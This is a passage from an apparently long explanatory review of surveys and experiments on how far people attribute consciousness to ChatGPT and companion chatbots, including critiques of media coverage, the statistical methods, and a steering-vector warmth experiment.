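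Live Science went further, claiming at the start of its article that most people believe LLMs have conscious experiences "just like humans". That would require most ratings to be near the top of the scale, but the median shows that most were near the bottom. The headline also attributes the belief to ChatGPT users, although the researchers surveyed US residents in general. Further down, the article does give the 67% figure and correctly describes it as the share of people who saw some possibility of conscious experience.

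Futurism's *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality* attributes the misconceptions to "ChatGPT's most active users", but the two-thirds figure is for the whole sample, not for active users alone. Futurism also claims that frequent users came to see ChatGPT as a thinking and feeling entity as they used it. The survey questioned people only once, so it didn't measure what they thought before they started using ChatGPT.

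Academic papers sometimes repeat the stronger version too. Peters distinguishes carefully between kinds of attribution, but introduces the subject by writing that in recent surveys a majority "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious". Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, keeps to the phrase "some degree". The scale supports the weaker claim that two-thirds of Americans don't completely rule out that ChatGPT is conscious, which is also true of many philosophers.

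### Thinking and feeling

Colombatto and colleagues report that respondents rated ChatGPT as highly intelligent but as having little or no capacity for emotion. When the researchers repeated 20 of the ratings in 2024, the averages were 59 out of 100 for the thinking items, such as memory and planning, and 12 for the feeling items, such as guilt and hope.

People gave ChatGPT an average of 25 for conscious experience, which is odd if they think it feels almost nothing. One explanation is that some of them were partly rating its cleverness. Live Science reports that the researchers thought non-experts don't understand phenomenal consciousness the way a neuroscientist or psychologist would. The cleverness explanation also fits Gray's survey, where consciousness was associated almost equally with feeling and thinking. Another explanation is that people find it easier to rule out a particular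 emotion, such as guilt, than to rule out experience of any kind.

People who rated ChatGPT higher for consciousness also tended to rate it higher for the mental states that usually go with subjective experience, which is why Colombatto and Fleming call the attributions robust. Random clicking wouldn't produce this pattern, so many respondents must have had some stable view of ChatGPT. But part of the agreement may come from habits in answering surveys, since a person who avoids the ends of one scale probably avoids them on the next. The pattern also shows only who gave higher ratings than whom, not whether someone who gave a 16 believed or doubted that ChatGPT is conscious.

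### The same question in Poland

*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* put a similar question to 1,736 people in Poland, recruited through a national online panel. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to it. The American figure was seven points lower, a slightly bigger gap than chance would usually produce with samples of these sizes. But the surveys differed in language and recruitment, so the gap is not good evidence that Poles are more inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT.

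The Polish researchers conclude that their result closely mirrors the American one. It does show that the 67% wasn't a quirk of one small sample, and their own figure, 74%, has a smaller margin of error because their sample was larger. However, they counted answers in the same way, so the 74% also combines people who are convinced that ChatGPT is conscious with people who barely entertain the idea.

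Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning respondents attributed slightly more consciousness to ChatGPT. The researchers describe these links as small and exploratory, meaning that they were looking for patterns rather than testing predictions. In a sample of 1,736, a correlation of about 0.05 passes the usual test for statistical significance but accounts for only about 0.25 per cent of the variation.

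The Polish researchers use Epley's theory of anthropomorphism to explain why so many people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT. One reason they suggest is that people know little about how LLMs work. The result for education fits this only loosely, because a degree in law or history, for example, doesn't teach how LLMs work. The study's abstract reports links with age, education and politics but mentions none with chatbot use, so it doesn't provide a second test of the American finding about heavy users.

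### Why heavier users gave higher ratings

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. They had expected the opposite, Colombatto told McKenzie, because frequent users might come to see ChatGPT as a tool.

The link between using ChatGPT and rating it as conscious can be statistically significant but weak. With 300 people, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to be significant, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9%. Heavy users can also give higher ratings without most of them thinking ChatGPT is conscious. If daily users averaged 35 and people who had never tried it averaged 20, for example, both groups would still be sceptical on average.

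The most obvious explanation is that using ChatGPT makes it seem more conscious. Reinecke argues that language is a strong signal of a mind, because communication normally makes sense only between agents. People also tend to see agents where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes and asked them to describe what happened. All but one described the shapes as if they were alive, for example as fighting or trying to escape. One theory is that this tendency helped our ancestors survive, since mistaking the wind for a predator is much less dangerous than failing to notice a real one.

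If language triggers the tendency to see minds, that would explain why almost everyone is tempted to see one in ChatGPT better than it would explain why heavy users are tempted more. Heavy users are exposed to more of the chatbot's language, but a few sentences might be enough for the full effect, as a short film was for the viewers in Heider and Simmel's study.

Colombatto told McKenzie that the researchers don't know whether using ChatGPT more leads people to think it is conscious, or whether people who already think so use it more.

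Age could also explain the link, because younger people in the Polish survey attributed slightly more consciousness to ChatGPT, and younger people tend to use chatbots more. Enthusiasm for technology could explain it too, especially in July 2023, when ChatGPT was still new and its frequent users were early adopters. Frequent ChatGPT users may also be the ones who use companion apps, which the group asked about separately when it repeated the survey in 2024.

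A single survey like this one can't show which of these explanations is right. It does count against the idea that frequent users are, on the whole, the biggest sceptics, but it doesn't rule out the researchers' original idea that using ChatGPT makes it seem more like a tool. Suppose ten people try ChatGPT for the first time, and five rate its consciousness at 40 and five at 10. The first five are intrigued and become daily users, and with experience their rating falls to 35. The other five lose interest and stay at 10. A survey would then show that daily users attribute far more consciousness to ChatGPT than other people do, even though using it had lowered every daily user's rating.

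## The 2024 repeat with separate measures of chatbot and companion use

In July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked a new group of US adults to rate ChatGPT on the consciousness scale from the 2023 survey. This time they asked separately about the use of chatbots, companion apps and voice assistants. The more often people used companion apps, the more conscious they rated ChatGPT. When the researchers accounted for companion app use, frequent chatbot users gave about the same ratings as everyone else, contrary to what the 2023 survey had suggested.

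The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people who think ChatGPT is conscious are more willing to take its advice, so they also gave everyone a quiz in which ChatGPT appeared to suggest answers. About half of the respondents did the quiz first, and the rest started with the ratings.

### How 500 people became 410

The researchers originally planned to recruit 200 people, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. The results from the first 200 on consciousness and advice were unclear. The researchers then registered a second plan to add people in batches of 50 until the evidence was clear either way or the sample reached 500. The evidence was still unclear when they reached 500 and stopped.

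Looking at the results before deciding whether to collect more data makes a false finding more likely, so the researchers also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 3 means that the data are three times as likely if there is a link as if there isn't, and a factor of one third means the reverse. The stopping rule concerned only consciousness and advice. The results on AI use are exploratory, meaning that the researchers hadn't committed to a prediction beforehand.

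The researchers excluded 90 of the 500 people, 82 of them for failing checks during the quiz. The quiz occasionally asked which answer ChatGPT had just given, and people had to get at least 70% of these questions right. A typical person saw about four, but the number varied at random, and someone who saw only three would have been excluded after one mistake. This fairly strict rule matters for the comparison with 2023.

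### Lower ratings than in 2023

Of the remaining 410 people, 57% gave ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness. The mean rating was 21.51 and the median was 6. In 2023, the share was 67%, the mean about 26 and the median 16.

Most of the drop came from people who ruled consciousness out altogether. The share choosing 1 rose from 33% to 43%, while those who chose a higher number averaged about 37:

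(21.51 − 0.43 × 1) / 0.57 ≈ 37

The same calculation for 2023 gives about 38. People who allowed for some possibility of consciousness therefore rated it about as high in 2024 as in 2023, but there were fewer of them.

Ratings of 20 other mental states again split into intelligence, which averaged 59.39, and experience, which averaged 12.25. Consciousness ratings were correlated with experience ratings and, more weakly, with intelligence ratings. The correlation with intelligence supports the suspicion that some people are partly rating ChatGPT's intelligence when they rate its consciousness.

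### Chatbots and companion apps

Respondents reported how often they used each kind of AI by choosing one of eight answers, from "I've never used these" (scored 0) to "More than once a day" (scored 7). The researchers put all three kinds of use into one regression, so each slope in the table is estimated with the other two held constant.

| Kind of AI | Median use | Points of consciousness per step of use | 95% interval | Over six steps |
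|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | about once a day | −0.02 | −1.27 to 1.24 | about 0 |
| Chatbots | about once a week | 0.30 | −1.01 to 1.60 | about 2 |
| Companion apps | never | 4.50 | 3.24 to 5.76 | 27 |

The usage scale has six steps between never and about once a day. Those six steps are associated with a difference in attributed consciousness of about 2 points for chatbots (6 × 0.30 = 1.8) and 27 points for companion apps (6 × 4.50). The 27-point difference is larger than the average rating in the whole sample.

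Based on the slope and the averages, the predicted rating for people with average use of the other two kinds of AI is roughly 14 if they have never used a companion app and roughly 41 if they use one every day. Even daily users would then be on the sceptical side of the scale, on average.

The 27-point estimate assumes that every step up in frequency of use has the same effect, so trying Replika a couple of times counts as much as going from weekly to daily use. At least half of the sample had never used a companion app, so the estimate for daily users is based on relatively few people. Companion use explains only about 11% of the variation in ratings that remains after controlling for the other two kinds of use.

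The result for chatbots doesn't rule out a link. At the top of the interval, ratings rise by 1.60 points for each step in use, so daily users could rate 9.6 points higher than people who have never used a chatbot, six steps below them. That difference would matter when the average rating is only 21.51. But the interval also includes a fall of about 6 points, and the Bayesian analysis favoured leaving chatbot use out of the calculation by about six to one. The difference between chatbots and companion apps is much more certain, because the top of the chatbot interval (1.60) is well below the bottom of the companion-app interval (3.24).

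### Why the earlier link with chatbot use disappeared

The most likely reason the 2023 link between ChatGPT use and attribution shrank in 2024 is that the researchers included all three kinds of use in the same analysis. If people who use companion apps also tend to use chatbots a lot, a link between companion app use and attribution will look like a link with chatbot use in a survey that asks only about chatbots.

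The overlap wouldn't have to be large. Voice assistants hardly matter here, so the slope for chatbot use on its own would be roughly

0.30 + 4.50 × *d*

where *d* is the number of extra steps of companion use that go with each extra step of chatbot use. If *d* is 0.3, the slope becomes 1.65, or about 10 points over six steps. In a sample of 300, that would probably be enough to count as statistically significant. The published results don't give *d*, but the data are public, so running the regression with chatbot use alone would settle whether this explanation works.

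The question about use also changed, from ChatGPT in 2023 to chatbots in general, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 2024. Someone who used Claude every day but had never opened ChatGPT would count as a heavy user in 2024, even though they were rating ChatGPT.

The people were also different. As chatbots spread beyond the early adopters of 2023 to people who use them because their job requires it, frequent use should become a weaker sign of a person's attitudes. But little of that spread had happened by 2024. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose only from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024. It reached 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, although the wording of the question changed in 2026.

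These figures also show that the sample used chatbots more than the general public did. The median participant used one about once a week, at a time when more than three quarters of American adults had never tried ChatGPT. Colombatto and colleagues recruited through Prolific, where heavy users are easy to find. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 people on Prolific in December 2025 and found that 92.7% had used a chatbot. They cite an Ipsos study for the BBC that put the share among the British public at 58% in 2026. Because so few people on Prolific have never used a chatbot, it is harder to tell whether non-users hold different beliefs.

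Most people, even on Prolific, have never used a companion app. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 20.2% had ever used one, and 7.6% of those used one daily, or about 1.5% of everyone surveyed. Companion use therefore can't explain much of the general public's belief in AI consciousness, however strongly it predicts belief in individuals.

### Why the average fell

Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the average fell because the two samples differed. They doubt that growing use of AI made people more sceptical, because use was linked to higher attribution in 2023 and brief exposure to ChatGPT raised attribution in an experiment.

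Their own result undermines part of this argument, since chatbot use was no longer associated with higher ratings. But it doesn't support the opposite view either. If average chatbot use had risen by a whole step between the two surveys, a slope of 0.30 would imply a rise of 0.3 points in the average rating. Even the bottom of the interval would imply a fall of only about one point, whereas the average actually fell by four. However, a comparison between individuals can't rule out a change that affected everyone, such as ChatGPT becoming less of a novelty even to people who had only read about it.

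The quiz doesn't explain the fall. People who took the quiz first gave ChatGPT an average consciousness rating of 24.18, compared with 18.71 among those who rated it first, but the Bayes factor of 0.76 is not good evidence of a real difference. The group that rated ChatGPT first is the fairer comparison with 2023, when there was no quiz, and its average is almost seven points lower than in 2023.

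The strict exclusions are a more promising explanation. People who pick numbers at random from 1 to 100 will average about 50. If the 82 people who failed the checks had answered that way, putting them back would raise the average from 21.5 to about 26, which is the 2023 figure, and the share above 1 from 57% to 64%. Careful screening alone could therefore produce a fall of this size, although these people may not have answered at random, and the effect on the comparison depends on how strictly the researchers screened people in 2023. Chance may also have contributed, because samples of 300 and 410 people will sometimes differ by four points when nothing has changed.

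### What companion use might indicate

Careless answers could also create a false link between using companion apps and attributing consciousness to ChatGPT. Most people never use these apps, so someone who clicks at random will usually look like a fairly heavy user, and will also tend to rate ChatGPT high on consciousness. The same person wouldn't stand out on chatbot use, because the average answer there is already near the middle of the scale. Random clicking would therefore produce roughly the pattern the researchers found.

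Random clicking can't be the whole explanation, however. About three in ten respondents would have had to click at random to produce a slope of 4.50, and their ratings alone would have pushed the average for experience above 15. The actual average was 12.25. A milder habit of agreeing with everything is harder to rule out.

Other studies have found the same difference among confirmed companion users. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) compared 82 regular Replika users with 135 non-users in early 2023. On scales from 1 to 7, users gave Replika 4.00 for consciousness and 3.60 for experience, while non-users gave it 3.01 and 1.96. The two groups' ratings of agency did not differ significantly. Companion users seem to differ from other people mainly in how much feeling they attribute to a chatbot, and much less in how capable they think it is. However, the non-users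 had only read a short description of Replika, so the two groups weren't judging quite the same thing.

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, compared 101 ChatGPT users with 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. This helps to separate the kind of chatbot from the amount of use. Replika users rated their chatbot's sentience at 5.43 on average, compared with 2.14 for ChatGPT users. Asked about AI in general, 27.7% of Replika users and 8.9% of ChatGPT users said that some existing AI is already sentient. The figure for ChatGPT users is below the 17% in the national AIMS sample and close to the 11% that AIMS found on Prolific, so heavy use of ChatGPT evidently doesn't lead most people to believe that AI is sentient.

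Each group in that study rated its own chatbot, so part of the gap in the sentience ratings may come from Replika itself, which its makers designed to seem caring. The 2024 study by Colombatto and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because everyone rated ChatGPT. Companion users in that study must either have applied a belief about one chatbot to another or have been more inclined to see minds in machines to begin with.

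There is some evidence that people are inclined to see minds in AI before they start using companion apps. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users tended more than ChatGPT users to anthropomorphise technology in general and to believe that artificial beings have a spirit. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, researchers stopped people at fairs, shops and a museum and asked what they believed about AI minds, then gave them 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. People who already attributed more experience to AI were more likely to see Jackie as someone they could feel in step with, and those who attributed more agency to AI were more likely to think that Jackie could inspire or improve them. People who expect to find a mind in a chatbot have more reason to want its company, but the study didn't follow anyone to see who went on to use a companion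 app.

Using companion apps could also influence how far people attribute minds to chatbots. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which the way a short video presented LLMs changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. Users of companion apps see the chatbot presented as a companion in every conversation.

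Although companion users made more of these attributions, Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference in how threatening the two groups considered AI. The Replika users' average was, if anything, lower.

### Who took ChatGPT's advice

The quiz had 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, has the larger or smaller population. After answering, people saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It differed from the respondent's answer on about 15 questions per person, and people switched in 58% of these cases. Switching hardly changed their scores, because the advice was right about 62% of the time, no more often than their own answers.

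People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Someone who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched about 8 percentage points more often (a slope of 0.31 percentage points per point of intelligence). The evidence for this relationship is strong, but the effect is modest compared with the enormous variation in how often people switched. Colombatto and colleagues call the relationship itself strong.

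Among people who gave ChatGPT similar ratings for intelligence, those who thought it had more feelings took its advice slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people treat memory and knowledge as signs of a reliable adviser, but may expect an emotional machine to be biased or unpredictable. They add that perceived feelings might make people more likely to take a chatbot's advice about relationships or mental health.

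How conscious people thought the chatbot was had almost no connection with taking its advice (the correlation was −0.10, about 1% of the variation). The data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one, so these results don't support the common worry that people will follow a chatbot's advice because they think it is conscious. The researchers explain the weak correlation by saying that ratings of consciousness reflect both intelligence and experience, which have opposite effects on taking advice that partly cancel out.

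By contrast, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. For trust in its quiz answers, the correlation was only 0.11. The researchers suggest that people may express trust but act more cautiously. A habit of giving high ratings could also explain the difference, since it would raise both consciousness and trust ratings without affecting whether anyone switched from Colombia to Germany.

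Similarly, companion users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less often, by 2.33 percentage points for each step up in companion use, or about 14 points over six steps. Manoli and colleagues measured two kinds of trust that may help explain this, since people can confide in a chatbot without trusting its answers to factual questions, such as the population of Colombia. Replika users were no more willing than ChatGPT users to rely on their chatbot's advice about school or work, but they were much more willing to confide in it.

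A single score for attributed mind would hide most of this. Someone who rates ChatGPT 80 for intelligence and 0 for experience has the same average as someone who rates it 40 for both, but is more likely to take its advice. A researcher with only the averages could easily conclude that beliefs about ChatGPT's mind are unrelated to trust.

The same problem could arise with fear, though this study measured neither fear nor self-direction. The items closest to self-direction were "choosing" and "deciding", which respondents rated about the same as memory and knowledge. Some respondents may have taken these items to mean that ChatGPT has a will of its own, and others only that it can pick the better of two answers.

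## Experiments on whether contact with a chatbot changes attribution

People who use companion apps rate ChatGPT as more conscious than other people do, but a survey can't show whether the apps changed their minds. Experiments can test this because researchers decide who talks to a chatbot, which kind and for how long. A few minutes of contact can raise attribution. After a month of talking to a friendly chatbot, people are more inclined to think that AI is conscious than after a month with a cold one. The longer experiments didn't compare using a chatbot with not using one, so it is less clear whether use itself raises attribution.

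### A few minutes of reading or chatting

The claim that brief contact with a chatbot leads people to attribute more mind to it goes back to *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023). Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, tested it in four experiments with LLMs such as ChatGPT, Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's answers, and others typed to the chatbot themselves. One of the researchers reports in a Psychology Today column, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), that after exposure people attributed more agency to the chatbot and, in some cases, more experience.

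Agency includes thinking and planning, so a higher agency rating isn't necessarily a sign of anthropomorphism. Someone who sees ChatGPT answer a hard question for the first time learns something about what it can do, and might reasonably rate its thinking higher. It is less obvious why the same answer should change their view of whether it feels pleasure or pain.

Reading chosen examples sometimes raised the ratings more than a live conversation did. The researchers suggest this is because many people treated the live chatbot like a search engine and asked it plain factual questions, whereas the examples displayed its humour and creativity. A common worry about such experiments is that people who see a chatbot perform can guess that the researchers hope for a higher rating. That doesn't explain the difference here, because the guess is just as easy to make after a conversation as after reading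 examples.

People who had more experience with chatbots before the experiments gave higher ratings overall, as did people with a strong general tendency to anthropomorphise. Researchers can't assign either of these at random, so these two results, like the surveys, can't establish cause.

Brief exposure to a chatbot's answers can also change how people see human minds. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) had participants rate their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human these are, before and after reading ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. After reading, participants rated their own minds higher but saw both agency and experience as less uniquely human. The study had 133 participants with an average age of 40, according to a summary of the same title by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist.

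The fall in uniqueness suggests that people credited something other than humans, presumably ChatGPT, with more of a mind. Oddly, the fall included feeling, although solving hard problems mainly demonstrates thinking. Perhaps people who change one answer tend to change the next one with it. According to the summary, self-ratings may have been higher because people play down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it directly with themselves, and worry more when they compare it with humanity in general.

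### What the chatbot writes

If examples can change attribution more than a conversation can, the content of the text must matter. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues studied which features of a text make an AI seem conscious. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, and three of the researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, such as fluency, empathy and logical reasoning. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated each one from 1 to 5 for how conscious it made the AI seem.

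The researchers ran a separate regression for each respondent:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (feature 1) + *b*₂ × (feature 2) + … + *b*₈ × (feature 8)

Each *b* after the first measures how far one feature raised or lowered that person's ratings. Every person rated all 99 passages, so a difference in ratings between two passages can't come from differences between the raters. The surveys of chatbot users can't rule out differences between respondents in this way.

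The eight features together predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. The AI seemed more conscious to 39 of the 82 when a passage presented it as reflecting on its own inner states, and to 35 when a passage expressed emotion. Displays of knowledge made it seem less conscious to 39. This supports Jacobs and colleagues' explanation for the results of their live conversations, since someone who asks ChatGPT factual questions will mostly get displays of knowledge.

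No feature affected everyone's ratings. The researchers sorted the 82 people into seven groups. Fluent writing made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another. A third group cared mainly about unexpected connections between ideas, and a fourth about whether the AI expressed opinions of its own. Some of the remaining 41 people, whose ratings the features didn't predict, may have already made up their minds about AI and given most passages the same score.

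The passages differed in many ways besides the eight features. A passage with a lot of self-reflection is probably about the AI itself, while one that shows a lot of knowledge may be about volcanoes, and the topic could affect the ratings. A stronger test would show people the same answer with and without the self-reflection.

At the end of the study, Kang and colleagues asked how likely it is that AI could be conscious. People tended to rate this as more likely if they used chatbots more often (rank correlation *ρ* = 0.31) or said they knew more about LLMs (*ρ* = 0.34). The second result fits poorly with the idea that people see minds in chatbots because they don't know how LLMs work, although people can overrate their own knowledge. Nearly half (46%) chose 4 or 5 on the five-point scale. Reading 99 passages may have raised that share, but the researchers can't check because they didn't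 ask the question beforehand.

### What people hear about chatbots

Most people learn about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and friends as well as from using them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether the way LLMs are described is enough on its own to change attribution. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without a computer science background to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video was under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. The videos differed in one section, which presented LLMs as machines that produce text by a certain mechanism, as tools suited to certain tasks, or as companions with intentions of their own.

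All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used factor analysis to sort the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological groups.

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

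The companion video raised the average ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by 0.53 each on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 9% of the range. The average for emotional capacities still stayed close to the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, which suggests that viewers were not only repeating what it had just told them.

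Videos presenting LLMs as machines or tools made no detectable difference to attribution. This is surprising, because explaining how something works seems likely to make it look less like a mind. Perhaps most people already thought of LLMs as machines, or a few minutes of explanation was too little to change their views.

In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. Five of the ten (free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness) came from the emotional group, although a psychologist using Gray's scheme would probably expect intentions and free will to be grouped with planning and reasoning. If people think feeling and wanting go together, a message that makes chatbots seem more emotional may also make them seem more self-directed. That would make it harder to separate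 the effects of the two perceptions on fear.

In the second experiment, people also answered eight factual questions, either before or after rating LLMs, with the help of written answers from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Answering the questions first made no overall difference to the ratings. But among people who had seen the companion video, the average rating of LLMs' cognitive capacities was 5.41 for those who answered the questions first and 5.83 for those who rated LLMs first. In the tool group, the averages were 4.79 and 5.33.

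These two results are weak evidence, because the researchers split people by video after finding no overall effect, and a few such splits will often turn up something by chance. But they suggest that contact with a chatbot can lower attribution when the chatbot performs badly. That would also explain why experiments on "exposure" don't all agree, since the term covers both reading Claude's best jokes and catching Theta contradicting itself.

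A milder change of wording seems to have less effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave people news stories that described LLMs in either human or computational terms, and found no effect on the mental capacities readers attributed to LLMs. The study had 529 participants, which should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found. A news story with a human metaphor is much less forceful than a video arguing that LLMs can be companions, so both results can be right.

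The video experiments provide firmer evidence than most research on short exposure, because they used random assignment, included a group that saw no video and produced the same result twice. They show that a few minutes of persuasion can raise attribution. But participants gave their ratings in the same session, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

### Three weeks with Replika

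Guingrich and Graziano had already found that regular Replika users attributed more consciousness and experience to the chatbot than non-users did. In both groups, people who saw Replika as more human also thought a relationship with it would affect their social lives more. Because the users had chosen Replika themselves, the researchers followed up with an experiment.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle. Participants were to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and upload screenshots as proof. The 155 people who finished, 78 of them in the Replika group, did so on more than six days a week on average.

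On days 7, 14 and 21, the participants answered 22 questions about the experience, agency, consciousness and human-likeness of whatever they had been using. Those who played word games had to say, for example, whether word games can feel pain. Some of them attributed some degree of mind to the games, perhaps because the games seemed like an opponent.

The trial does not show that using Replika raised attribution. Nobody rated Replika on day 1, so there is no baseline. The control group can't replace one, because its members rated Wordle or similar games instead of Replika. If the Replika group gave higher ratings, that would only show that people see more of a mind in a chatbot than in a game of that kind. To test the effect of use, the researchers would have needed both groups to rate the same chatbot before and after the three weeks.

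The trial does show which people attributed more mind to Replika. On day 1, before assigning anyone to a task, the researchers asked how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to. People in the Replika group who wanted these more went on to attribute more mind to it (*ρ* = 0.40). The same desire was almost unrelated to how people rated the word games (*ρ* = 0.07). Beliefs about AI on day 1 also helped predict the later ratings, which suggests that attribution partly reflected what people believed before the trial.

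Loneliness, however, had almost no correlation with attribution (*ρ* = 0.03). Lonely people who have given up on company may have less reason to look for it in a machine. The result seems to conflict with Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, which reports that lonelier people attributed more experience to LLMs, but not more agency, and that the strength of this link depended on how much they had used LLMs before. But Guingrich and Graziano averaged experience with agency, consciousness and human-likeness, which could hide a link with experience alone. Also, with 78 people, a correlation below about 0.22 would not have been statistically significant.

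People who attributed more mind to Replika also said it had more effect on their social interactions and relationships (*ρ* = 0.52), and they mostly described the effect as positive. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to attribute more mind to the chatbot, and that this attribution makes the conversations affect their dealings with other people. In their analysis, attribution accounts for 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect.

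The experiment randomised only who used Replika. It could not randomise how much mind each user saw in it, so the causal order is a guess. Some people may also give high ratings to everything. This could explain why word-game players who saw more mind in the games also reported a bigger effect on their social lives (*ρ* = 0.33), since seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to improve friendships. Attribution was not significantly related to a separate 18-question measure of social health in either group.

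Of those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Regular Replika users are evidently an unusual group, and assigning ordinary people to the app for three weeks doesn't make most of them regular users.

### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

The strongest evidence on repeated contact comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that varied how the chatbot behaved. It recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 89% finished. Each person talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an LLM from Meta. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have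 had personal experiences and confided in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

The researchers made the versions with a *steering vector*. As an LLM processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in these numbers that goes with seeking a relationship, and added more or less of it:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's usual list of numbers, *v* is the pattern and *h*′ is the altered list. The multiplier λ ranges from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, and at 0 the model behaves as normal. Altering the list works better than telling the chatbot to be friendly, because users can less easily talk it out of the behaviour. It also changes the chatbot's manner while leaving the underlying model the same.

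At the end of the month, people who had talked to the warm versions rated AI 11.0 points higher out of 100 on how conscious it *seems* than people who had talked to the cold ones. They also scored 4.9 points higher on whether AI really *is* conscious, which the researchers measured with five questions, including whether it has emotions and feels pleasure and pain. Most people in the study still believed that AI isn't conscious. The smaller gap on the second measure fits the idea that someone can feel as if they are talking to a conscious being without believing it.

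People found moderately warm versions of the chatbot the most engaging and likeable, and too much warmth put them off. But making the chatbot warmer steadily increased their belief that AI is conscious, even at levels of warmth they found off-putting.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the gap must come from how the chatbot behaved. But they asked about consciousness only at the end, and every participant used a chatbot. The warm versions may have raised belief in AI consciousness, the cold ones may have lowered it by convincing unsure participants that AI feels nothing, or both. The experiment therefore shows that the kind of chatbot matters, but not whether a month of use raises attribution compared with no use.

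To see whether repetition matters, Kirk and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 1,506 other people talked once to one of the versions and answered the final questions a month later. The gap in belief between the warm and cold versions was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. This gap differs from the one in the first experiment by about 4 points, which is at least twice the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate), as worked out from the published significance levels. Repetition therefore probably matters.

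The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations before they extend an impression of one chatbot to AI in general. However, the single conversation may have changed people's beliefs for only a few days, which would also fit the experiments that find an effect within minutes. A survey straight after the conversation would distinguish the two explanations.

Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how far they felt connected to the AI, felt understood by it and felt that it was aware of their thoughts and feelings. These ratings fell by an average of 1.7 points a week across all versions, or about 5 points between the first week and the fourth, and they fell faster for the warm versions. This is the experiment's closest measure of attribution over time, and the decline suggests that a chatbot seems less understanding as people keep using it. But the measure combines awareness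 with closeness, so people may just have felt less close to a chatbot that they still thought was aware of them.

People may also judge a new chatbot by one they already know. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a four-week study, users of AI companions at first saw a new chatbot much as they saw their own companion. By the second week, their views of the two differed more than at first on 16 of 22 measures. A similar habit might partly explain why users of companion apps gave ChatGPT such high ratings in the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues.

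In that survey, the predicted gap between people who use companion apps daily and people who never do was 27 points out of 100. A month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one moved belief by about 5 points. The scales differ, and a few minutes each weekday with a research chatbot is much less than some Replika users spend with theirs. But unless the effect keeps growing for a long time, most of the 27-point gap is probably due to who chooses to use companion apps.

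### A year or more

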